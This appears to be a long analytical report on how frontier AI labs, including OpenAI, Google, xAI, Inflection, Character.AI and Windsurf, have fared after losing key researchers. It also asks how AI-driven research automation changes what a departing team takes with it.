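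Meta's nine months also give a rough estimate of how long a company with all the property and few of the right people would need to build a competitive model, a question OpenAI's board faced in 2023. The estimate is probably too low for OpenAI's case, because Meta kept thousands of staff, could offer almost any salary, and wasn't asking anyone to join a company that its own employees had just abandoned.

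### Did the other labs slow down?

OpenAI lost the most people, more than 20. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told staff that he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". But the company had several thousand employees, and there is no sign of a slowdown in its releases. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, too soon for the departures to have made much difference. In April 2026 GPT-5.4 shared first place on the Artificial Analysis index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's general index in September with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's best model. Artificial Analysis ranked Astra lower at the time, but put its successor second in November.

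The labs' later rankings are weak evidence that losing researchers to Meta set them back. Anthropic, which lost two people to Meta, has since moved ahead of OpenAI and Google, which lost most of the others. But three labs are a very small sample, and the cause may run the other way. Researchers are more willing to leave a lab when they doubt its prospects, so Anthropic may have kept its people because it was doing well. Google's record doesn't fit the pattern neatly either. It shared first place in April, eight months after losing at least 13 people, then trailed the leaders by eight points in October and was back in third place three weeks later. Swings like these would hide any effect of a few departures the summer before.

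Apple is the only company where the damage may have been serious. It had lost only three people to Meta by the August count, but one of them, Pang, ran the team that built its models, and several more of that team left for other companies over the following months. In January 2026 Apple announced that its next generation of models would be based on Google's Gemini. But Apple had reportedly been considering outside models before Pang left, and that prospect seems to have demoralised the team. The departures may therefore have ended a project that Apple was already losing confidence in.

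Meta's hiring cost the larger labs mostly money. In August 2025 OpenAI reportedly gave special bonuses to about a thousand researchers and engineers, some worth millions of dollars, so Meta's offers also raised the pay of people it failed to hire.

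## What becomes of the company that people leave?

Most of the labs that lost researchers to Meta in 2025 lost a few dozen people out of thousands. OpenAI, Google and xAI have each lost leaders, such as a chief scientist, the people who ran research, or every founder but one, and still make competitive models. The smaller companies Inflection, Character.AI and Windsurf each lost their leading researchers to a buyer in a single deal, and none of them has built a frontier model since.

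### OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI's research leaders began leaving within months of Sam Altman's return in November 2023. Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founders, left in February 2024. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, announced his departure on 14 May. Jan Leike, who had led a team with him that worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, resigned within hours. John Schulman, another founder, moved to Anthropic in August. On 25 September the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, the chief research officer, Bob McGrew, and a vice president of research, Barret Zoph, all announced they were leaving. Lilian Weng followed in November and Alec Radford in December.

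By the end of the year, only three of OpenAI's eleven founders were still there. But OpenAI had about 1,700 employees that September, more than twice as many as during the board crisis, so even two dozen senior departures would have been less than 2% of its staff.

OpenAI kept releasing new models. It presented GPT-4o the day before Sutskever left, and released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, 13 days before Murati announced she was leaving. It announced a much stronger reasoning model, o3, in December 2024 and released it the following April. In July 2025, o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for second place on the Artificial Analysis index with 70 points, behind xAI's Grok 4 with 73, according to OODA Loop's *xAI gave us early access to Grok 4*. GPT-5 put OpenAI back in first place a month later, eleven months after Murati's announcement, and in November 2026 the company was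 second.

Some of that success belongs to the people who left. OpenAI's credits for o1 include Sutskever, and o3 built on the same work. GPT-5 is better evidence that the company could manage without them, because it is the first major model OpenAI released well after they had all left.

OpenAI also had successors ready. Jakub Pachocki, who had led the work on GPT-4, became chief scientist on the day Sutskever's departure became public, and Mark Chen later took over McGrew's job. Sutskever had hardly been at work since the board crisis, so his colleagues had already been running research without him for six months.

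The departures are hard to blame for OpenAI's loss of its clear lead. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in March 2024, when Sutskever, Murati and McGrew all still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI had also done most of the work on the disappointing GPT-4.5 before they left. There is no evidence that they would have spotted its problems sooner had they stayed, though they might have.

The departures more plausibly explain a change in what OpenAI studied. It had promised the team led by Sutskever and Leike a fifth of its computing power, and it dissolved the team within days of their leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that summer that nearly half of the roughly thirty people working on the long-term risks of AI had gone. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", so the company's priorities had probably begun to shift before he resigned. None of this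 would lower OpenAI's place on a capability index, even if the company lost the whole line of research.

### Google and the authors of the Transformer

The team that introduced the transformer in a 2017 paper left Google much more slowly. The first of its eight members left that year, and the last, Llion Jones, left in 2023. Most of them founded companies, including Cohere, Character.AI and Essential AI. Łukasz Kaiser went to OpenAI and later worked on its reasoning models. Axios reported that Nvidia has since hired the team behind Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, the paper's first-named author.

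The eight people who wrote "Attention Is All You Need" couldn't take the transformer away from Google, because Google had published it for everyone. Google also still knew how to use it. In April 2022, after most of the eight had left, the company presented PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights that was among the best of its day.

Google also had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Noam Shazeer, one of the eight, had helped build it, and he left that year, frustrated that Google was so slow to turn it into a product, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026). So Google's trouble in late 2022 had little to do with missing know-how. Google missed the early lead because it was cautious about releasing chatbots, and that caution also drove away Shazeer, who could have helped it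 take the lead.

Google got Shazeer back in August 2024 through a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, the company he had founded with Daniel De Freitas. He became one of three technical leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, as did Gemini 3 that November. But an experimental version of Gemini 1.5 Pro had already reached first place on 1 August 2024, the day before he and Google announced his return, so the recovery can't be credited to him alone. He and hundreds of other people probably helped Google stay near the top.

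Shazeer announced on 18 June 2026 that he was leaving for OpenAI, after about 22 months. Google's $2.7 billion had also brought it several other researchers (Neowin, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI*, 2026) and non-exclusive rights to Character.AI's technology (Quartz, 2026), so it paid less for him than the roughly $123 million a month that the full sum would imply. John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic two days later, and on the Monday Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5%. Kahn attributes the fall to the two departures, though stock markets were also falling around the world at about that time.

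Shareholders seem to have overestimated the importance of the departures, at least for Gemini. Jumper won his Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and his loss matters more for Google's scientific work than for its chatbots. Gemini had also slipped before either man resigned. By June, Kahn writes, Google's best models often ranked outside the top five. Google's next large model was due about four months after its last, and in that time Anthropic had released two significant updates and a whole new class of model. Current and former staff told Kahn that Google DeepMind was bureaucratic and averse to risk. Shazeer is thought to have made much the same complaints in an anonymous memo years earlier.

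Jeff Dean, another of Gemini's three technical leaders, left in August, so Google had lost two of the three in about two months. But by mid-November it was back in third place. On 18 November Artificial Analysis wrote that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence" with Gemini 4 Neon, which was slightly better than the previous model and about 17% cheaper per task.

Google had presumably started much of the work on those models while Shazeer and Dean were still there, so its 2027 models will be a better test of what it lost. But it has thousands of AI researchers, its own chips and plenty of money, and so far the departures look more like a result of its problems than a cause.

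### xAI without its founders

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven other people, most of them from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Jimmy Ba had co-written the paper on Adam, a standard method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Igor Babuschkin, the chief engineer, came from DeepMind. They had no shared training stack to build on, but Musk could raise enormous sums. In 2024 xAI built the Colossus data centre in Memphis, which grew to more than 200,000 AI chips. Grok 3 reached the top of Chatbot Arena in February 2025, and that July Grok 4 became the first xAI model to lead the Artificial Analysis index.

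The founders had begun to leave by then. Kyle Kosic, who ran infrastructure, went to OpenAI in mid-2024. Christian Szegedy left in February 2025, Babuschkin in August, and Greg Yang in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). On 2 February SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI for $250 billion in shares, and the other seven founders were gone within eight weeks. Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, and Ba resigned within a day of each other. Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, and Ross Nordeen were the last to go, in late March, according to *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (The Next Web, 2026). About a dozen senior engineers had also left by mid-March, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These departures were still a small part of a company with well over a thousand employees.

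As with Meta's models, the rankings in this table are comparable from row to row but the scores are not.

| Date | Best Grok model's place on the Artificial Analysis index | Founders still there, besides Musk |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | First, with 73 | 9 |
| April 2026 | Behind Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | 0 |
| 8 July 2026 | Fourth, with 54; behind Anthropic and OpenAI | 0 |
| 12 August 2026 | 61, level with OpenAI; behind Anthropic | 0 |
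| 27 October 2026 | Not among the top six models | 0 |

Grok lost first place while most of the founders were still at xAI. GPT-5 overtook it in August 2025, and by the end of the year, when eight of the eleven founders remained, Google and Anthropic had also released better models. The Next Web reports that Ba resigned amid tension over demands to improve the models' performance, so the bad results may have caused the founders' departures rather than resulted from them.

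The departures did stop at least one project. Toby Pohlen left only weeks after taking charge of Macrohard, an attempt to build an AI agent that could do any office job, and xAI then reportedly paused it. Musk said in March that the company "was not built right first time around" and had to be rebuilt from the foundations. He had an incentive to blame people who had just left, but he also admitted that xAI's coding tools couldn't compete with Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and he began looking through old job applications for good candidates the company had rejected.

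The Next Web concluded that no amount of capital could rebuild a research culture once the people who created it had left, which soon looked too pessimistic. In July SpaceXAI, as the company now calls itself, released Grok 4.5, which scored 16 points more than Grok 4.3 on the same tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). Grok 4.6 added another five points in August, less than five months after the last founder left. Its score of 61 was behind only Anthropic's best models, which scored 63 and 62, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026).

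Some of this recovery may have been possible only because Musk could buy new people. Grok 4.5 was the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Musk had hired two of Cursor's engineers in March, and in August SpaceX finished buying the whole company for $60 billion (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Cursor had already trained its own coding models, and its many users gave it a good idea of what programmers needed. Grok 4.5 did especially well at coding and other work as an agent.

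Chips mattered as well. Musk said Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion weights, three times as many as its predecessor, and a larger model would usually score higher even with the same methods. Kroiss's team may also have begun some of the pretraining before he left, since a run of that size can take months. The recovery still makes it likely that a company with money, chips and most of its engineers can replace its research leaders within about six months, though it doesn't prove that the founders were dispensable.

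SpaceXAI has found it harder to stay at the top. It launched Grok 4.7 in late September (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*), but a month later no Grok model was in Artificial Analysis's top six. Meta's score also fell when the index changed, so the new tests may explain this more than the founders' absence does.

The departures had no visible effect on the value of the chips. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. That is $3.75 billion a quarter before costs, while SpaceX's AI business lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. A board that lost its researchers might also be able to support the company on rental income for a while. But a chip that Anthropic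 is using can't train the next Grok, and leasing it out helps a competitor get further ahead.

It is less clear what happened to the rest of xAI's $250 billion value. SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds, complained to the US financial regulator that SpaceX's prospectus mentioned neither the founders' departure nor any test of whether xAI's assets had lost value as a result. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC owned no SpaceX shares and had criticised the company before. Still, its concern was reasonable, because much of the price must have been for what xAI might build, and seven of the people who were supposed to build it left within two months of the sale. Investors didn't seem to mind, and SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed in June.

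### When a buyer takes the core team

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company hires a smaller one's leading staff and pays to license its technology, but doesn't buy the company. The smaller company carries on without them. These deals are the closest thing so far to a sudden walkout, although the smaller company's owners agree to the deal and get paid.

Microsoft made the first of the three deals, with Inflection, in March 2024, four months after offering to hire everyone at OpenAI. Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, employed some 70 people and ran a chatbot called Pi. Twelve days after Inflection released Inflection-2.5, a model it said came close to GPT-4, Microsoft announced that it had hired two of the three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Most of the staff soon followed. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, nearly all of it for a licence to Inflection's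 models, and Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a modest profit.

Inflection kept its weights, its brand and Pi. But four months later Meta gave away a model about as good as GPT-4, so the weights were no longer worth much. Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses under a new chief executive, Sean White. It released more models that October, and White said soon afterwards that it would no longer compete to build the next generation of large models.

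The British competition authority decided in September 2024 that the deal counted as a merger, because a team and its know-how could make up a business in their own right. It allowed the deal because Inflection was a weak competitor in Britain. But the team didn't get Microsoft to the frontier quickly. Suleyman's division released a preview of its first large model in August 2025, 17 months after he arrived, and it ranked thirteenth on Chatbot Arena. Microsoft still had OpenAI's models to sell, so it may not have been in a hurry.

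Character.AI lost a smaller share of its staff but much the same kind of people. Shazeer, De Freitas and about 30 of its 130 or so employees went to Google in August 2024, including most of those who trained its models. The company stopped training large models from scratch and began adapting open-weight ones. Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in 2025, said the company had given up its founders' ambition to build AGI. It kept its app, in which people chat with invented characters, and a year after the deal the app still had about 20 million monthly users, roughly the same number as before.

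Windsurf made a coding tool and had trained its own small family of models for it. OpenAI agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion in the spring of 2025, but the deal fell through, partly because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology could have extended to Windsurf's, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. On 11 July, Google hired chief executive Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of researchers (Garfinkle, *OpenAI’s $3 billion deal with AI coding startup Windsurf collapses*, 2025). Google reportedly paid $2.4 billion and took no stake in the company (Bloomberg, *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent*, 2025).

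Three days later, its competitor Cognition agreed to buy what was left of Windsurf. According to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Windsurf, Cognition got the intellectual property, the product, the trademark and all the remaining staff. SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025) reported that most of the 250 employees had stayed until then. Three weeks after the purchase, Cognition laid off about 30 of them and offered the rest money to leave, which suggests that it mainly wanted the product and its customers.

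| | Inflection | Character.AI | Windsurf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired by | Microsoft, March 2024 | Google, August 2024 | Google, July 2025 |
| Reported price | $650 million | $2.7 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Who went | Two founders and most of 70 staff | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | Both founders and about 40 of 250 staff |
| What stayed | Weights, brand, Pi | App, brand, about 20 million users | Product, brand, customers, some 200 staff |
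| Its own models afterwards | One more set, then no large ones | Adapts open-weight models | Cognition trains coding models for it |
| Price divided by people hired | About $11 million | About $90 million | About $57 million |

The bottom row assumes that 60 people left Inflection. The share of staff who left is a poor guide to what each company lost. Character.AI kept three-quarters of its employees and still gave up on large models, because the quarter who left included the people who knew how to train them. OpenAI's losses in 2024 sound worse when listed by job title, but it had someone who could take over almost every job.

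### What did Google pay for Windsurf's people?

Of the three, only Windsurf has prices for both the whole company and a part of it. OpenAI had offered $3 billion for the whole company. Google paid $2.4 billion and left behind the brand, the customers and most of the staff. By subtraction, the people who left would be worth $2.4 billion (80%) and everything else $600 million (20%).

But Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that only about half of Google's money, $1.2 billion, was pay for Mohan, Chen and roughly 40 others. The other $1.2 billion or so went to the investors. The pay alone is 40% of OpenAI's offer and averages about $29 million per person, though the founders presumably got much more than that and the others less.

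Even $29 million overstates what Google paid for their know-how, because some of it is wages. The pay covers "multiple years", according to EMARKETER's *Google and Cognition divvy up Windsurf to boost AI coding*. If an ordinary senior AI engineer at Google costs $2 million a year, 42 of them would cost $336 million over four years, which leaves about $860 million as the premium for these people. On that basis, they were worth less than a third of the company.

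The other half went to the investors, who had put $243 million into Windsurf, according to PYMNTS. In return, Google got their consent and a licence that let Mohan's group keep using what they had built. The founders had duties to the investors, who might well have sued if Mohan and Chen had simply resigned and taken their best engineers to Google. The deal also let Google avoid the long review that a full purchase would have needed, though PYMNTS notes that regulators have begun to look at whether companies use such deals to escape oversight.

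Google was also keeping the team from OpenAI, which had been about to get it. Shutting out a rival can be worth a lot, but that value doesn't measure anyone's skill. Microsoft had a similar motive when it planned to hire OpenAI's staff in 2023.

The price of what remained is even harder to work out, because Cognition hasn't disclosed what it paid. SiliconANGLE reported that Windsurf had annual sales of about $82 million. At ten times sales, a fairly ordinary multiple for a young AI company that year, the business would have been worth $820 million. Added to Google's $2.4 billion, that is more than OpenAI had offered for the whole company. The total can be higher because Google's licence wasn't exclusive, so Windsurf could sell the same technology twice. Windsurf had also lost its founders on the Friday and needed a buyer by the Monday, which probably lowered the price Cognition paid.

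The business seems to have done well since. Sacra's *Cognition* estimates that Cognition's own product had annual sales of $73 million just before the purchase. Windsurf's $82 million would bring the total to $155 million. Sacra puts the combined company's annual sales at $492 million in May 2026 and $1 billion in September. Nobody outside Cognition knows how much of this growth came from Windsurf's customers, but the product clearly kept some value without the people who had designed it.

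The people who left did well too. In November 2025, four months after they moved, Google launched a coding tool called Antigravity. Mohan introduced it, and developers soon found traces of Windsurf's code in it. This is about as fast as a team can hope to rebuild anything, because they moved together, had a licence to their old work, and joined a company with its own frontier model and plenty of chips. A coding tool is also much quicker to build than a frontier model.

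The price per head varies about eightfold between the three deals, even though the researchers were broadly similar. Inflection's team was cheap probably because the company had found no way to make money from Pi and had few other options. These prices mostly reflect each side's bargaining position, so they are a poor guide to how much capability moved.

### Losing people slowly, or all at once

A rough calculation shows how much worse a sudden exit is than a gradual one. Suppose a lab needs 100 experienced researchers. A newcomer has to work beside an experienced researcher for a year to become one, and each experienced researcher can train two newcomers at a time.

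If a lab has 100 experienced people, each able to train two newcomers a year, it can withstand losing 97 of them over four years. About 24 leave each year, and the 76 who remain can easily train 24 replacements, so the lab is never short of more than a quarter of its experienced people. If all 97 leave in one week, the remaining three can train only six newcomers in the first year. The lab then has nine experienced people after one year, 27 after two and 81 after three, and returns to 100 in the fourth. Losing 60 at once is far less serious, because the other 40 could train all the replacements within a year. If all 100 leave, no one is left to train replacements.

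OpenAI and Google have mostly lost famous people a few at a time. They promoted colleagues who had worked beside those people for years, and they kept hiring. This is probably why these widely reported departures have had so little visible effect on their releases.

In practice, a lab can hire experienced replacements from elsewhere, as xAI did from Cursor and Meta did from OpenAI, which would shorten those four years a great deal. But it needs money to do that, and good researchers have to want to come. Musk could offer them one of the largest clusters in the world and more than a thousand remaining colleagues. A lab that had lost 97% of its staff might still have a large cluster, but it would have few colleagues to offer.

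Inflection and Character.AI are weak evidence that a company can't recover from suddenly losing its core team, because neither really tried. Both were struggling to pay for ever larger models before their deals with Microsoft and Google, and this was one reason their founders were willing to leave. The money from those deals went largely to investors, not into a new research team. The two cases are better evidence about small companies that can no longer afford to compete than about a lab with billions of dollars and hundreds of millions of users.

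## Does AI that does research change what leaves with the staff?

Most of the departures so far happened when people did nearly all of a lab's research. By late 2026 the leading labs' own models write most of the code and run many of the experiments. Those models and the chips they run on stay with the company, so a lab that loses its staff may now keep a good part of its ability to do research.

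### How much of the work do the models do?

Anthropic has published the most figures. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) takes the figure in its title from one of the company's securities filings. According to the same filing, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

Those numbers measure code output, which isn't the same as progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warned in October 2025 that engineers might be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce lots of low-value code. Models have improved a lot since then, but the warning still applies to the 45-fold figure.

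Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a more useful estimate. It puts the share of the company's research and development work led by Claude at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude led this work under human supervision, so the 26% is not the share that would continue if the staff left. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

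METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. That was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported up to 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. This fits with OpenAI's announcement that September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

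METR also spent months studying Anthropic from the inside. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the speed-up is probably due to AI doing research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. The company told investors it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has.

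All of this evidence shows what AI adds while the staff are there to direct it. Nobody has measured what it would do if most of them left.

### Would the chips sit idle?

An example shows when AI would protect a lab from a walkout. Suppose a research project used to take 100 hours of a researcher's time, and AI cuts this to 20 hours of deciding, checking and interpreting. Suppose also that the lab has only enough chips for twice as many projects as its full staff used to complete. The table gives the number of projects the lab can complete, as a percentage of the number it completed before it had AI.

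| Human hours per project | Full staff | Half the staff leave | 97% of the staff leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 3% |
| 20 | 200% | 200% | 15% |
| 1 | 200% | 200% | 200% |

If each project needs 20 hours of human attention, losing half the staff doesn't reduce the number of projects the lab can run, because chips were already the limit and the remaining half can keep them busy. But a walkout on the scale OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023 would cut the lab's output by more than 90%. The 3% who remained could keep the chips busy only if each project needed about an hour of human attention.

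The labs don't seem to be near that last row. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, so people's time still limits some of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written in April 2026 about a new Claude model, suggests another way to estimate the loss. Redwood guesses that if a lab's staff worked about five times as fast, its overall progress would only double, because progress also depends on things such as compute. If the same relationship held in reverse, a lab that lost four-fifths of its research labour would still improve its models half as fast as before. But Redwood was estimating the effect of faster work, not of missing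 people, and the calculation treats all researchers as interchangeable. The table has the same weakness, since it counts projects without considering whether they are the right ones.

### What daily work leaves behind

A company may also keep some of what its former staff knew. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) defines "expertise capture" as the absorption of workers' knowledge and judgment into AI resources that their organisation controls. Suppose an engineer corrects an agent's training script. The system logs the correction, the company adds it to the training examples, and the next version of the agent learns from it. By then nobody could separate that engineer's contribution from everyone else's. An engineer who leaves keeps the skill but loses the prompts, examples and stored memory that expressed it, while the company goes on using them.

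The best evidence that this works comes from customer support. Ekelhart and colleagues describe a study of more than 5,000 support workers who received an AI assistant trained on the conversations of their most successful coworkers. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and the least experienced workers gained most. The assistant had passed on some of the skilled workers' know-how, which they might never have written down.

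AI research is a less favourable case than customer support, because support workers have thousands of similar conversations, while a lab decides how to pretrain its next big model perhaps a few times a year. Its logs would contain a lot about debugging and very little about choosing a direction. Staff may also withhold knowledge, as Ekelhart and colleagues note workers begin to do when they expect a company to reuse their contributions against them. At an AI lab, though, withholding knowledge could mean giving up the tools everyone works with. Meta already records employees' screens and keystrokes to train agents, which might prompt staff to hold back.

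Even a full record of the work can leave out the reasons for it. Shaw (2026) describes several attempts to have AI recover a program's design from its code in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote to software engineers. The attempts mostly identified the parts and how they fit together, but not the ideas that had led to that structure. Shaw also reports that Ford is now trying to rehire senior engineers because it lost critical knowledge after trying to replace people with AI. An AI lab probably keeps better records than Ford did, since its researchers explain much of what they want to their agents in writing.

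### Rules that nobody wrote down

*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well a model can work in a codebase whose authors have gone. It tested coding agents on 25 real projects, several of them in reinforcement learning and model optimisation. The agents had to write missing functions that passed the project's tests. An agent using the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 19% of the tasks. When it was given all the existing code that each function depended on, it completed about 23%, and summaries of that code barely helped further.

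Most of the trouble came from unwritten rules, a form of tacit knowledge. In one project, the software put each user's question into a standard template before searching for matching documents. The search worked properly only if the documents had gone through the same template, but this rule was not written in the code. The agent's version ran without an error but failed every test, and the agent never looked for a rule it might have missed.

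Jiang and colleagues then let the agent practise. They removed the contents of other functions in the project, had the agent rewrite them, and ran its versions and the originals on the same inputs. Wherever the results differed, the agent noted the rule it had broken, and the system showed it the note whenever it later worked on the relevant code. This raised the score with DeepSeek to 32%. With GPT-5.5 the score rose from 16% to 43%, but with Qwen3.6-Plus, a Chinese model, it rose by less than two points. Only about a third of the DeepSeek gain came from the practice itself, because notes the agent made from reading the code raised the score to 27%.

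Labs now have much stronger models than these, so the percentages are probably out of date. The method matters more here because it needs the original code to practise on. A company can run such exercises on its training stack after the people who wrote it have left, but the leavers can't unless they have a licence. The agent still failed most of the tasks, though, and the rules it learns this way describe what the code requires but not whether the approach is worth continuing.

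### Can a model choose the next project?

If AI models can do every part of research except judge what to work on, a lab depends on its staff only for that judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models have that judgment, using proposals for AI safety research. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and where the raters felt strongly confident. Models had to pick the better proposal in each pair.

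The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With so few pairs, each model's margin of error is about ten points either way, and Baig and colleagues found that almost all the models' scores were consistent with guessing. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it, so better general ability doesn't seem to have helped.

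The human score is less impressive than it looks, because Baig and colleagues deliberately kept the cases on which people tend to agree. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. A LessWrong reader of *TASTE* also calculated that the raters had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models could do little thinking and no web searches. Most importantly, the test measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong. If good researchers disagree this much about what is worth doing, replacing a lab's leaders would change its direction, but it is hard to say in advance whether the new direction would be worse.

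*IdeaTaste* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing models' ideas with what researchers went on to do. Given the literature up to 2025, six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. The proposals covered much the same tasks and methods as papers published in 2026, but rarely shared their concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI judged the AI proposals weakest on their chance of success. The AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst of all, so the models don't seem to have found good directions that researchers had missed.

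But there is strong evidence on the other side. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested models and 24 human experts on eight research problems with a clear score to improve. Each could use a single AI chip for 40 hours, and a separate AI wrote all the code, so the test measured only how well they chose experiments and interpreted results. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (range 1.15 to 4.37). Each attempt cost $282 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for the experts.

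Jaffe and Sherburn found no truly new idea in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, but they found none in the experts' submissions either, so this does little to show that humans are better. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was just luck, while the best human researchers measured the role of luck at the start. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tried used computing roughly half as efficiently, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

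These tests suggest that models can now choose the next experiment well when someone has already defined the problem, but are still poor at choosing the problem. A lab that lost the people who tune and test its training recipe could replace much of their work with models, but would have a harder time replacing whoever decides which recipe to develop. This difference may not last long, because the best models' compute efficiency in *TasteVal* has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

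### What leavers can rent

Staff who leave also benefit from AI. Rewriting a training stack used to take a large team, but a dozen people with good coding agents can now do much of it, which should shorten the time they need to rebuild. This makes a company's existing code, and the ability to write it, less valuable to keep than in 2023.

The providers' terms are an obstacle, though. OpenAI's standard terms have long prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic's prohibit using Claude to build a competing service or train competing models, and Google has a similar rule for Gemini. Read literally, these rules could stop a spinout lab from letting Claude write its training code. Wired's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025) reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI that August because OpenAI's staff had broken the terms by using Claude's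 coding tools. A provider would find it harder to notice a new lab of twenty people, but if they had just left that provider, it would know who they were.

Open-weight models are safer for leavers to use. DeepSeek, for example, released its reasoning model R1 under a licence that lets anyone train other models on its output. But open models are several months behind the best closed ones, so the leavers would have a weaker research assistant than they had before. They would also lose access to any models their old lab hadn't released. A team that joined another frontier lab would have neither problem.

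Staff who leave take one new kind of know-how with them, how to organise research that AI carries out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If a lab's way of working with its models is that valuable to rivals, they could also benefit from hiring the people who remember it.

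### A smaller group with more leverage

Departing staff probably take less of a lab's capability with them than in 2023, but that capability is concentrated in fewer people. AI has made most engineers easier to replace, but this is much less true of the people who decide what the agents should work on. Each of their decisions also now directs far more work. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. A board might now survive the loss of several hundred engineers more easily than the loss of twenty research leaders.

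Axios reports that labs racing to automate research still place extraordinary value on the very few people who know how to direct it. It also reports that some researchers expect their expertise to command a premium for only a little longer, and worry about losing bargaining power as AI takes over more of the work. Staff who believe this have a reason to use their leverage soon. *Four views of AI automation* predicts that models will make a growing share of the decisions inside labs, until "lab" and "model" mean nearly the same thing. If that happens, a lab would lose very little of its capability in a walkout.

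The most useful measure would be how many hours of human attention a research project needs, and from whom. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* proposes a standard list of research tasks that would separate writing the code for an experiment from deciding which experiment to run next. OpenAI's November report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), already tracks where its researchers spend their time and how much the company uses agents relative to its labour costs.

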